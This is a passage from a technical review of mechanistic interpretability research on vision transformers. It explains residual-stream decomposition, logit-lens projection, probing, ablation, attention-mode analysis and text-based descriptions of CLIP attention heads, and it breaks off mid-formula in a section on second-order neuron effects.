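# Mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers: what published work covers and where coverage is thin

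## What a vision transformer computes and what counts as a mechanistic study

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), and it has since become a standard way to turn images into vectors that other systems can use. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of such a network compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. That paper is about language models, but much of the work on images borrows its description of the architecture.

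### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the model, with patches 16 pixels on a side. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all, and each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each list into a vector of width 768 (the two numbers happen to coincide at this model size). The network adds a position embedding to each vector, which is a learned vector specific to the patch's place in the grid. One extra learned vector, the CLS token, goes at the front of the sequence and corresponds to no patch, so 197 vectors enter the first layer.

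Twelve layers follow, each with an attention block and then an MLP block. The attention block contains 12 heads. From every token a head computes three short vectors of width 768 / 12 = 64, namely a query q, a key k and a value v, and it compares each token's query with every token's key:

A = softmax(q kᵀ / √64)

head output = A v

The softmax turns each row of comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one. The first row of A holds the CLS token's weights for itself and the 196 patches. The head's output at the CLS position is the weighted average of their value vectors, and another learned matrix maps this average back to width 768.

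The MLP block then processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768. Attention is therefore the only route by which the content of one patch can reach the vector of another, and Murphy (2026) bases *From independent patches to coordinated attention* on this fact. After the twelfth layer, a classification head takes only the CLS vector and returns one score per class, or 1,000 scores for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The network has about 86 million parameters.

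### Why the output splits into contributions

Neither kind of block overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to that vector. Write z₀ for the CLS vector at the start, and a₁, m₁ for what the attention block and the MLP block of layer 1 add at the CLS position, and so on up the layers. The final CLS vector is then

z₁₂ = z₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Its attention terms can be split further, by head and by token. Descriptions of attention usually join the outputs of all the heads end to end and multiply them by one large matrix, but cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same result as a sum of separate head outputs. Each head's output is itself a weighted sum over tokens. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023)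 therefore write the attention part of an image's representation as a sum with one term for every combination of layer, head and token. For ViT-B/16, that gives 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 attention terms, plus 12 MLP terms and the starting vector.

If the classification head is a single linear layer, the score for "tabby cat" is a linear function of the final vector. Because that vector is a sum of component outputs, the score can be split into one number per component, and a researcher can see which attention heads raised it and which lowered it.

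A layer normalisation just before the output complicates this, because it divides the vector by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation during the run and treat them as constants for that image. This leaves a constant term, which they divide equally among the other terms as a bookkeeping step that provides no information about the network.

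A more serious limit is that the sum credits only direct contributions. If a head in layer 3 writes something that the MLP block in layer 9 turns into evidence for a cat, the sum credits that evidence to layer 9. Gandelsman and colleagues leave out such indirect effects, and so do Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, who automated the split for a wider range of architectures. They concede that a complete account of the mechanism needs the indirect terms. They also warn about the word "token". The term for position 40 in layer 11 refers to the vector that layer 11 receives at that position, which may already carry information from all over the image.

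### Three training regimes

What the parts of a ViT compute depends on how it was trained, and most research on ViTs uses models trained in one of three ways. One is supervised classification, in which every training image has a class label and training adjusts the weights so that the right class scores highest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, and larger datasets of up to 303 million.

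CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text, so it has no fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the model, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. An image encoder, often a ViT, and a text encoder each produce a vector in a shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, one encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each class and picks the class whose vector is closest to the photograph's. The shared space also helps interpretability, since a researcher can compare the vector that an attention head contributes with the vectors of ordinary sentences.

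DINO trains a model, including its CLS token, without labels or text. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) train a student network to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same image. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to predict from a small part of the image what the teacher computes from most of it. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's.

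The training regime affects a vision transformer's internals. Caron and colleagues observed that attention in the last layer of a DINO model traces the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports how closely masks made by thresholding the attention weights match the true objects. Their Jaccard similarity (the shared area divided by the combined area, scaled so that 100 is perfect) is 45.9 for a DINO model and 27.3 for a supervised ViT. A finding about supervised ViTs may therefore not hold for DINO.

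These models also differ in their training data. When Balasubramanian and colleagues removed the contributions of one layer after another, starting from the last, the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP and of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, soon fell to zero. Accuracy declined slowly for the original DINO and the supervised models, which, unlike CLIP and DINOv2, had all learned from ImageNet. In that experiment, the results split by training data, and labels made no obvious difference. Ready-made models being compared often differ in both training data and objective.

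### What does not carry over from language models

Many tools built for language models run on a ViT with little change, but the results are harder to interpret. Joseph's early 2024 post, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, lists several reasons, of which the lack of a vocabulary is perhaps the most basic. A language model has a fixed table of about 50,000 tokens, and a researcher can often translate an internal vector by finding the tokens that match it best. A ViT has no such table. Its patches are continuous, so the same feather in two different lights gives two different vectors. Joseph's example is a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 ImageNet classes can serve as a makeshift dictionary, but they name kinds of thing and are poorly suited to describing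 colours and textures.

Attention in a ViT also runs in both directions. In a typical language model, a token can't draw on later tokens, so information moves only forward through the text. Every token in a ViT can draw on every other, and it may be unclear which way information is flowing. Language researchers have closely studied induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, but Joseph notes that the usual definition breaks down when there is no "earlier" or "later". A ViT classifier also makes a single prediction for the whole image, at the CLS token, while a language model predicts the next token at each position.

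Patch size is another choice with no close counterpart in text. Reducing the patch width from 16 pixels to 8 increases the number of tokens for the same image from 197 to 785, and the number of attention weights in each head from about 39,000 to about 616,000. Even with 16-pixel patches, the tables of attention weights were too large for Joseph's interactive viewer, so she supplied a small model with 32-pixel patches for people who wanted to inspect heads by eye.

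The difference that probably hinders research most is that controlled experiments are harder to run on images than on text. To find the parts of a language model that handle names, a researcher can change only "Mary" to "John" in a sentence, so any difference inside the model comes from the name. There is no obvious way to make such an isolated change to an image. Turning a cat into a dog alters the outline, the fur, the shadow and dozens of patches. Covering the cat with a grey square produces a picture unlike most of the training data, and the network's response may have more to do with the square than with the missing cat. Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the abstract of a talk about models that combine images and language, attributes the shortage of mechanistic work on these models to the lack of effective ways to corrupt an image. Joseph, Suresh and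 colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, which describes an open-source toolkit for this research, attribute slow progress in vision to a lack of accessible software and pre-trained weights. Both explanations may well be right, but a toolkit addresses only the second problem.

### Terms for parts and methods

A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the image, such as stripes. They use directions rather than single coordinates because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues point out that, leaving layer normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the network's behaviour.

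Neurons inside an MLP block are a natural unit to inspect because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. But many are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated properties, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. One response to this problem is to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a larger dictionary of features from the activations.

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, or of the connections between them, that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour, such as telling cats from dogs. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that one component often encodes several features and that one feature may need several components, so each behaviour may not have its own part.

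A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a network's activations while the network stays frozen. If a probe on layer 6 can separate indoor from outdoor scenes, then layer 6 holds that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. A probe's accuracy also depends on how it is trained. Caron and colleagues tested the quality of frozen DINO features with a linear classifier and found that its accuracy varied widely with the learning rate, so they added a nearest-neighbour test that has almost nothing to tune.

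Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on it. Ablation replaces a component's output and measures how much worse the network performs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and if later layers never received zeros there during training, some of the drop in performance comes from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which keeps what all images have in common and removes what was specific to the current image. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another image. The network does produce such values, but they carry information about the other image.

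The result of an ablation also depends on whether later layers receive the change. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablate only direct contributions, so they replace a component's term in the final sum with its mean while later layers still receive its original output. If accuracy barely falls, the component adds little to the output directly, but accuracy might still fall sharply if the component were removed from the later layers' input too.

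Activation patching makes a similar substitution with a chosen pair of images. A researcher runs the network on an image of a cat and an image of a dog, copies one activation from the dog run into the cat run, and checks whether the prediction moves towards "dog". Joseph reports a head in layer 11 where patching the CLS position alone flipped a prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. This is a single demonstration, and she lists as open problems whether the head does the same on other images and what the rest of the circuit looks like.

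### Where the boundary lies

Here, a study counts as mechanistic if it makes a claim about a network's internal components or representations, such as what a head writes to the residual stream or what a layer encodes. This excludes most heatmap explanations, which highlight the regions of an image that most influenced a single prediction. A heatmap may show that a bird's beak mattered, but not which layer picked out the beak or how. Gandelsman and colleagues add that heatmaps cannot show the effect of properties without a location, such as an object's size or shape. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations are often unreliable.

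A heatmap study counts as mechanistic if it draws a conclusion about the network's internals. Some heatmap methods use gradients or attention weights from inside the network but draw conclusions only about the input, so they don't qualify. Gandelsman and colleagues' study does, because its heatmaps show which patches contribute, through one particular head, to a direction labeled "isosceles triangle", and so describe what that head does.

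Other authors define mechanistic work differently. Elhage and colleagues have in mind reverse engineering, a stricter standard that a probe result alone would hardly meet. Murphy describes two directions within mechanistic interpretability, tracing circuits and decomposing representations into features. For vision, he also cites broader studies of what ViT layers represent, including the DINO paper, and he separates all of this from methods that attribute a prediction to the input. A LessWrong post, *bridging the vlm and mech interp communities for multimodal*, distinguishes the field by its purpose. Its author is unsure how far current work on circuits and sparse autoencoders is rediscovering older research on causal inference and disentanglement, but thinks the current work differs in aiming to control or audit a model.

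Classifying studies as mechanistic by their purpose is awkward, because the same probe on the same layer would count in a paper about AI safety but not in one about image retrieval. Classifying by the claim a study makes avoids this problem, but it also includes a good deal of work that was not presented as mechanistic.

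## Reading layers and attention patterns without intervening

In the earliest work that counts as mechanistic under this definition, researchers mostly record a network's activations without changing them. They compare these activations between layers, translate them into classes or images, or look at which tokens attend to which. Several of these studies also altered a network or its input to check a particular point.

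### Early comparisons with convolutional networks

When ViTs appeared, the established image models were convolutional neural networks, in which each unit of an early layer responds only to a small neighbourhood of pixels and the neighbourhood widens from layer to layer. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, asked whether ViTs go through the same stages. Two networks have no coordinates in common, so one can't compare their layers number by number. Raghu and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of images. For each layer, one fills a table with the dot product of every pair of images' activation vectors and then centres the table so that its rows and columns average zero. Calling the two centred tables K′ and L′,

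CKA = ⟨K′, L′⟩ / (‖K′‖ ‖L′‖)

where ⟨K′, L′⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The score is 1 if the two layers arrange the images identically, even if the coordinates of one are a rotated or rescaled version of the other's.

The layers of ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, fell into distinct stages, with little similarity between lower and higher layers. ViT layers were much more similar to one another throughout the network. The lower half of a ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's, and the last third of the ViT's layers resembled none of the ResNet's.

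Raghu and colleagues traced the uniformity to the skip connections, the paths that carry the residual stream past each block. They compared the length of the vector on the skip connection with that of the vector the block adds to it. In the first half of the network, the CLS vector receives relatively small additions while the patch vectors receive large ones. In the second half, the pattern reverses. As a check, they trained new ViTs without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block then no longer resembled the layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block reduced performance by 4%.

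Newer measurements suggest that the change with depth is uneven. *FATE* (2026), a method for detecting anomalies in images, compares the vectors at the same position in neighbouring blocks of a 24-block DINOv2 model. Their cosine similarity is between 0.85 and 0.93 at most boundaries, but it falls to 0.28–0.39 after the first block, to about 0.78 a third of the way through, and to 0.65–0.69 just before the last block. These figures aren't directly comparable with CKA, because rotating the coordinates would lower the cosine similarity but leave CKA unchanged. They also cover only neighbouring blocks, and small changes can add up to a large one over many blocks.

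### Feature visualisation and the last layer

Researchers use feature visualisation to investigate what a layer represents, which similarity scores don't show. They synthesise an image that activates one unit as strongly as possible. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise a unit's activation, summed over all patches. They penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and at each step they shifted the image, altered its colours and added noise so that the result would not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. They then placed the synthetic image beside the ImageNet photographs that activated the same unit most.

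The method failed on queries, keys and values, producing high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers. It worked on the 3,072 numbers inside the MLP block. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the network packs too many concepts into the narrower vectors and has room to separate them in the wider one. In the MLP blocks, features progressed from edges and textures to parts and then whole objects, as in convolutional networks. CLIP models also had units for more abstract themes, including one for morbidity. Researchers dispute whether such pictures reliably show what a unit does.

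The activation maps of these units were surprisingly local. A layer-5 unit that seems to represent gravel was active on the patches of a pebbly road but not on the lizard sitting there, although attention lets every patch draw on every other from the first layer. This locality disappeared in the last layer. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the classification head to single patch vectors from the end of the network instead of the CLS vector. Accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.75% across patch positions, against 84.20% for the normal model. They also kept the CLS token out of the first 11 layers, and the model still classified 78.61% of images correctly. They concluded that the last layer pools information from the whole image into all tokens.

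This may be compatible with Raghu and colleagues' finding that each patch vector in the final block still resembles its own location in the input more than any other, although the two results seem to conflict. A vector can carry both the class of the whole image and some trace of its original location, and high accuracy from every patch doesn't show that all patches hold the same information. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) offers some support for this reading. Linear probes recovered a patch's position almost perfectly from early layers of a supervised ViT and of DINOv2, and with about 20% accuracy from the deepest layers. Some positional information therefore remained readable, though much of it had been lost or become hard to read.

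### Projecting a token into class space

The classification head of ViT-B/16 is a matrix E with one row per ImageNet class. Training fits E only to the final CLS vector, but every vector in the residual stream has the same width, so a researcher can apply E to any of them to get 1,000 class scores. This is the image version of the logit lens used on language models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

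Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, brought the method to ViTs. For the vector x of token i after block b they compute

p = E x

and sort the classes by score. They then measure how near the top the correct class comes:

r = 1 − (number of classes with a higher score) / (number of classes)

If no class outscores the right one, r is 1, and if ten of 1,000 classes do, r is 0.99. In the last block, r was exactly 1 for 61% of patch tokens in ViT-B/32, 67% in ViT-B/16 and 73% in the larger ViT-L/16. Average r rose from block to block for both patch tokens and CLS tokens. It became high earlier for patches showing the object than for background patches, but was high for both by the deeper blocks.

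Vilas and colleagues tested where the patches in ViT-B/32 get this information. When they set all attention between different patches to zero, the share of patch tokens with the correct class on top fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, so patches can't build it up alone. When they removed the object's patches from the input, the share among background patches fell from 56.24% to 38.68%. Those background patches presumably still had the correct class on top because the network had learned which surroundings go with which objects.

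Researchers can also apply the same matrix, E, to weights. Each neuron in an MLP block has a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream when it is active, and multiplying that vector by E shows which classes it favours. In deeper blocks, Vilas and colleagues found vectors that matched individual classes much better than the vectors in an untrained network did. The matches were stronger in MLP blocks than in attention blocks, which made weaker updates to more of the tokens.

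A low score from the lens can mean either that the information is absent or that an early layer holds it in a form that E doesn't fit. The language-model paper *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) documents models in which the plain lens returns the input word at many layers, and proposes training a small translation for each layer to correct this. In some inner layers of ViTs, linear probes trained by Vilas and colleagues decoded the class better than the lens did, which suggests that the lens misses information there too.

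Joseph's 2024 post on the Prisma toolkit shows the patch-level projection as a picture, called the "emoji logit lens". The lens applies the classification head to each patch vector and prints the emoji for the highest-scoring class at that patch's position in the image. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, it labeled the patches on the cat "cat" and those on the toilet "toilet", roughly outlining both. Across layers, the prediction changed from "dog" before the ninth block to "cat" one block later.

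These outlines were unexpected because the loss depends only on the CLS token, so patches aren't penalized for carrying the wrong class or rewarded for encoding the object they show when it differs from the image's label. Ghiasi and colleagues partially explain the class information: the transformer treats the CLS token and the patches alike, so whatever gathers it for one token tends to do so for all. But that would lead us to expect the same class in every patch, and it doesn't explain why the toilet patches stay "toilet". Joseph's evidence is a handful of photographs without a segmentation score. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, which makes it harder to tell a map that follows the objects from one with the same class in every patch.

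The fixed list of classes also distorts the maps. The maps labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel" and children playing with a lion "abaya", a robe that is one of the ImageNet classes.

### Translating activations into pictures

To get around the fixed list of classes, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) turned activations back into images in *Decoding Vision Transformers*. Training probes instead would have required deciding in advance which properties to look for. They used the 48-block CLIP encoder that serves as the front end of the image generator Kandinsky 2.2, and passed its intermediate vectors straight to the generator. This technique, the Diffusion Lens, comes from earlier work on text encoders. Applied to the residual stream, it produced pictures that began to resemble the input around layer 30.

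For single attention heads it mostly failed. Many heads gave similar pictures that looked nothing like the input. The Diffusion Steering Lens tries to repair this by amplifying one head's output and silencing everything that later parts would make of it. It uses two runs, one on the real image and one on random noise. If x is the head's output on the image and x* its output on the noise, the method substitutes

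x_new = x* + α (x − x*), with α = 100

into the noise run. Every later head and MLP block then keeps its output from the noise run, so that x_new reaches the generator only through the residual stream. With small values of α the pictures were noisy, and above 10 they were stable. Strictly speaking, this is no longer observation, because the method has to manipulate the network to produce its reading.

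Takatsuki and colleagues tested the pictures by ablation. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the input changed the model's output more than removing other heads, though removing some heads with a close resemblance had little effect. They suspect that other components compensated. They also pasted an object such as a flower onto ImageNet photographs, had a vision-language model pick out the heads whose pictures showed a flower, and ablated those heads. This moved the output back towards that of the original photograph, almost as far as ablating heads chosen directly by their effect on the output, and further than ablating random heads from the same layers.

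These tests support using the method to find heads that matter, but they are weaker evidence that the details of a picture are right. Amplifying the vector a hundredfold may change what it represents, and a generator trained to make plausible images will add details that weren't in the vector. The paper acknowledges both risks. The visual comparison also uses only eight photographs and one model, and the method needs an encoder that already has a matching generator.

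### Predicting errors from layerwise scores

Most applications of the lens follow the CLS token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), for instance, uses it to find the layer at which the correct class first ranks highest. In *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman (2026) asked whether changes in a model's predictions across layers can reveal that its final prediction is wrong. They trained a separate linear head for each layer of a frozen ViT-Large instead of reusing the model's own classification head. They then collected the scores of the predicted class and its strongest competitors from the last several layers, along with measures of stability such as how often the leading class changes and how early the model settles on its final prediction. A linear classifier used these features to predict whether the model was wrong.

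The metric is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when errors rank above correct predictions. A random ranking gets a score about equal to the error rate.

| Dataset | Error rate | Best rival method | LogitDynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.34% | 0.6098 | 0.6458 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.91% | 0.4197 | 0.4430 |
| Places365 | 44.5% | 0.7283 | 0.7232 |

The best competing methods used only the model's final scores, so the intermediate layers help on ImageNet but not on Places365, a dataset of scenes. The CIFAR-100 result is uncertain because the test split contains only about 100 errors. Including the stability measures made little difference, lowering the score by 0.011 on average when training and test data came from the same dataset and raising it by 0.016 when they came from different ones.

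The layerwise heads are new classifiers, each trained on the correct labels. Disagreement among several classifiers is a sign that a prediction may be wrong, whether or not the network itself switches between candidate answers, so these results don't necessarily show that it does.

### What attention patterns show

The simplest statistic to compute from a ViT's attention weights is how far each head attends. Raghu and colleagues measured this over 5,000 images as the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. The lowest layers had both short-range and long-range heads, while the highest layers had only long-range heads. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, rather than on the much larger dataset used for the other models, did not develop the short-range heads and performed worse.

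Some early heads depend on position in a more specific way. In the first layer of her model with 32-pixel patches, Joseph found what she calls a corner head, an edges head and a modulus head. The model receives its 49 patches as a single sequence, with no markers between the rows of the image. In a grid seven patches wide, patches 3, 10 and 17 are in the same column, so a head that follows columns has to pick out every seventh patch. The network must have learned this layout through its position embeddings.

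An attention map shows where the weight goes and leaves open what about the two tokens produced it. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, looked for the answer in the weights. Before the softmax, and leaving out the scaling factor, the score between tokens i and j depends on the query and key matrices only through their product:

score = xᵢᵀ (W_qᵀ W_k) xⱼ

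Singular value decomposition splits this product into a sum of independent terms, 64 per head in a ViT-B:

score = Σₙ (xᵢᵀ uₙ) σₙ (vₙᵀ xⱼ)

Each term, or mode, pairs a direction uₙ in the querying token with a direction vₙ in the token it attends to, and σₙ is the strength of the pairing. Tokens attend to others like themselves if uₙ and vₙ point the same way, and a token with one feature attends to tokens with a different one if they are perpendicular. Individual query and key vectors are partly arbitrary, because one can change the basis of both without affecting any score, but the modes stay the same.

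In many ViTs, the average alignment of uₙ and vₙ was high in early layers and fell with depth. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a shift from grouping similar patches to gathering context. Their examples of modes from a DINO model include an animal's face attending to its eyes, nose and mouth, and a fish attending to the person holding it. They chose these examples from the images that scored highest for each mode, so they show the mode at its clearest and are weak evidence of its typical behaviour.

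Pan and colleagues also found the broader trend in a separate test of attention maps. They ran 16 models on 2,001 images, each showing a group of similar objects and one that differs. In most models, early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, and deeper layers attended increasingly to other objects and the background.

Training affects the pattern. In DINO models and several others, the alignment rose again in the last few layers. It also rose in SimMIM, which learns by filling in masked patches, but the rise disappeared after researchers fine-tuned SimMIM to classify images. This comparison is more informative than most because it follows one model through a change of objective. Pan and colleagues left out the value matrix, so their analysis describes why one token attends to another but not what information passes between them.

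*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* extends the approach by first splitting each token's vector into an average over all images and positions, a part that depends only on position, and a remainder that depends on the image. Substituting this sum into the score shows how much of each mode comes from position and how much from content. The study applied the method to a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model of the same size, using 5,000 ImageNet images. It found that content-content interactions dominated in both models, followed by content-position interactions, which had a larger share in DINOv2. Individual heads specialised, some of them in purely positional interactions. Joseph's corner and column heads would belong to this positional group, which accounts for only a small part of attention overall. The study links the differences between the models to self-supervision,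 but the models also differ in training data, patch size and register tokens.

### Readable information and used information

Vilas and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the information that can be read from it. They trained linear probes to decode the class at every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, ranked the patches by how well the probes could read the class from them, and removed patches in that order. This ranking did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's accuracy. A ranking based on class projection did much better, letting them discard up to 60% of the patches without losing accuracy. They present this as an advantage of projection over probing, but some of it may come from gradients, which the better ranking also used to measure how the CLS token's class score would respond to more attention on each patch.

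Like probing, class projection can find information that the model doesn't use. In a standard ViT classifier, the head receives only the CLS vector, so whatever the last block writes to the patch tokens has no effect on the prediction. Yet the correct class ranks first in 61% to 73% of those patch vectors in the three standard models. Vilas and colleagues also examined a variant that has no CLS token and classifies from the average of all patch vectors. In that model the final patch vectors do determine the prediction, but the correct class ranked first in only 52% of them.

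## Tracing an image representation to individual heads and neurons

Projecting a token into class space shows what information its vector holds, but not which parts of the network supplied it. CLIP's image vector is easier to trace because it is a sum of contributions from known components. Gandelsman and colleagues used this sum to describe single attention heads in words. Later studies applied the idea to neurons and to other models, and some tested the descriptions by removing heads.

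### The image vector as a sum

After the last layer, CLIP multiplies the CLS vector by a learned matrix P, which maps it into the space that images share with text. P is linear, so one can apply it to every term of the residual sum separately. The contribution of token i through head h of layer l is

c(i, l, h) = P · α · W · z

where z is the token's vector on entering the layer, α is the CLS token's attention weight on it, and W is the product of the head's value and output matrices. Adding these terms over all tokens gives the contribution of one head. Adding them over heads and layers gives the contribution of one image location. Each result lies in the shared space, so its dot product with the vector for "an image of a dog" is the amount it adds to the match with that sentence, before CLIP divides by the lengths of the two vectors.

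A toy case shows the bookkeeping. Suppose the shared space has two dimensions, the text vector for "red" is (1, 0) and the one for "round" is (0.6, 0.8). The two overlap, as they might if red things in the training captions were often round. Head A responds only to colour and head B only to shape:

| Image | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Blue ball | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
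| Red cube | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Blue cube | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

For the red ball, the "red" score is 3 from head A plus 1 from head B. The "round" score is 1.8 from head A plus 2.2 from head B, so head A raises it even though its output carries no information about shape. As a result, the red ball scores 4.0 for "round" and the blue ball only 2.8. Mean ablation of head A replaces its output with (2, 0) on every image. Both balls then score 3.4 for "round" and both cubes 1.8, so colour no longer affects the "round" score.

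### Which layers contribute directly

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's direct contribution with its average, on three CLIP models trained on two billion image–text pairs. Ablating the direct contributions of all MLP blocks at once lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.22% to 67.04% in ViT-B/16, from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14 and from 77.95% to 76.30% in ViT-H/14. Ablating those of all attention blocks except the last four also made little difference, but ablating the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore described only the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L.

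### Describing a head with text

Their algorithm, TextSpan, looks for sentences that account for the variation in a head's output. It uses variation because a head that added the same vector to every image would do nothing to tell images apart. The researcher first collects the head's contributions c for many images and encodes a pool of candidate sentences, keeping only the part of each sentence's vector that lies in the space the head can write to. For each sentence, TextSpan takes the dot product of its vector with the head's output on every image, and it selects the sentence for which these numbers vary most. If r is the selected vector, it then subtracts the explained part from each output,

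c ← c − (⟨c, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r

and does the same to the vectors of the remaining sentences. The search then repeats until it has, say, 60 sentences.

In the toy case, head A's output has a variance of 1 along "red" and 0.36 along "round", so TextSpan selects "red", which accounts for all the variation. For head B the variances are 0 and 0.64, so it selects "round". Subtracting that direction leaves some variation, because head B writes along (0, 1) and the text vector for "round" is (0.6, 0.8). "Red" is the only sentence left, so it becomes head B's second description, although the head's contribution to the "red" score is the same for all four images. Entries after the first describe the variation that remains after the earlier directions are subtracted, so they may not name anything the head detects.

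The pool of sentences also affects the outcome. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for general image descriptions, looked at the first results, and requested more sentences of the kinds they had noticed, such as those about colours and letters, which produced 3,498 sentences. Having many colour sentences in the pool makes it easier for a colour head to get a coherent list.

To check how much the sentences capture, they projected each late head's output onto its 60 selected directions and replaced everything else in the sum with its mean. ViT-L still reached 72.77% on ImageNet, against 75.25% for the full model. This is limited evidence for the sentences themselves. ViT-L has a width of 1,024 and 16 heads per layer, so a head's output can vary in only about 64 directions, and 60 well-spread directions will cover most of them whatever the sentences mean. The comparison between pools is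 more informative, because the generated sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors did for every number of directions from 10 to 60.

### The roles of late heads

Some heads in ViT-L have very uniform lists of sentences. The first five for head 1 of layer 22 describe a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Those for head 8 of the same layer mention five different letters of the alphabet, and those for head 10 of layer 23 mention numbers and groups of people. Other heads are associated with colours, animals, textures or places. The patch terms support some of these labels. In a head labelled as geographic, for example, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower in a photograph of Paris contribute most to the direction "Photo taken in Paris, France".

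Many lists have no such theme. The list for head 4 of layer 21 begins with dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack sentences that describe its role, or that the head may make sense only together with others.

They tested the place labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify a bird on the wrong background. They labeled the heads by hand from each head's sentences, then mean-ablated the direct contributions of the heads labeled as encoding location. The table gives accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Its middle row is the best of five attempts at removing ten random heads.

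| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L, removing heads at random can raise accuracy by ten points, so an improvement after ablation doesn't by itself confirm a head's label. Choosing heads by their labels adds another 15 points in ViT-L, but only five or six in the other models. Removal also lowered accuracy for waterbirds on water, where the background had helped, from 69.8% to 62.3% in ViT-H and from 93.1% to 92.1% in ViT-L.

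Grouping the same terms by location instead of by head gives a heatmap for any sentence. Applying a threshold to the heatmap outlines the object, with no training on outlines. On 4,276 annotated ImageNet images, this method labeled 75.21% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.27% for the best of six earlier heatmap methods. Its average Jaccard similarity to the true regions was 54.50%, compared with 47.47%. This is good evidence that the late patch vectors contributing to CLIP's output keep information about their own locations. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because the heatmap adds all of them together.

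### Neurons and second-order effects

The decomposition misses MLP neurons, partly because only a neuron's activation at the CLS position enters the final sum directly. If the neuron is active on a patch, its output reaches the CLS token only through a later attention head. In CLIP, the direct terms from the MLP blocks are also nearly the same for every image, so replacing them with their means changes little.

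The obvious alternative is to mean-ablate a neuron's activations and let the change run through the rest of the network. But many neurons carry similar information and later components may compensate, which hides what the neuron was doing. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore measure one intermediate route, from the neuron through every later attention head and then straight to the output. If p_i is the neuron's activation on token i, w the vector it writes, and a_i the attention that the CLS token pays to token i in a later head with matrix W, the second-order effect is

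φ = Σ over later heads and tokens of (p_i a_i) · (P W w)

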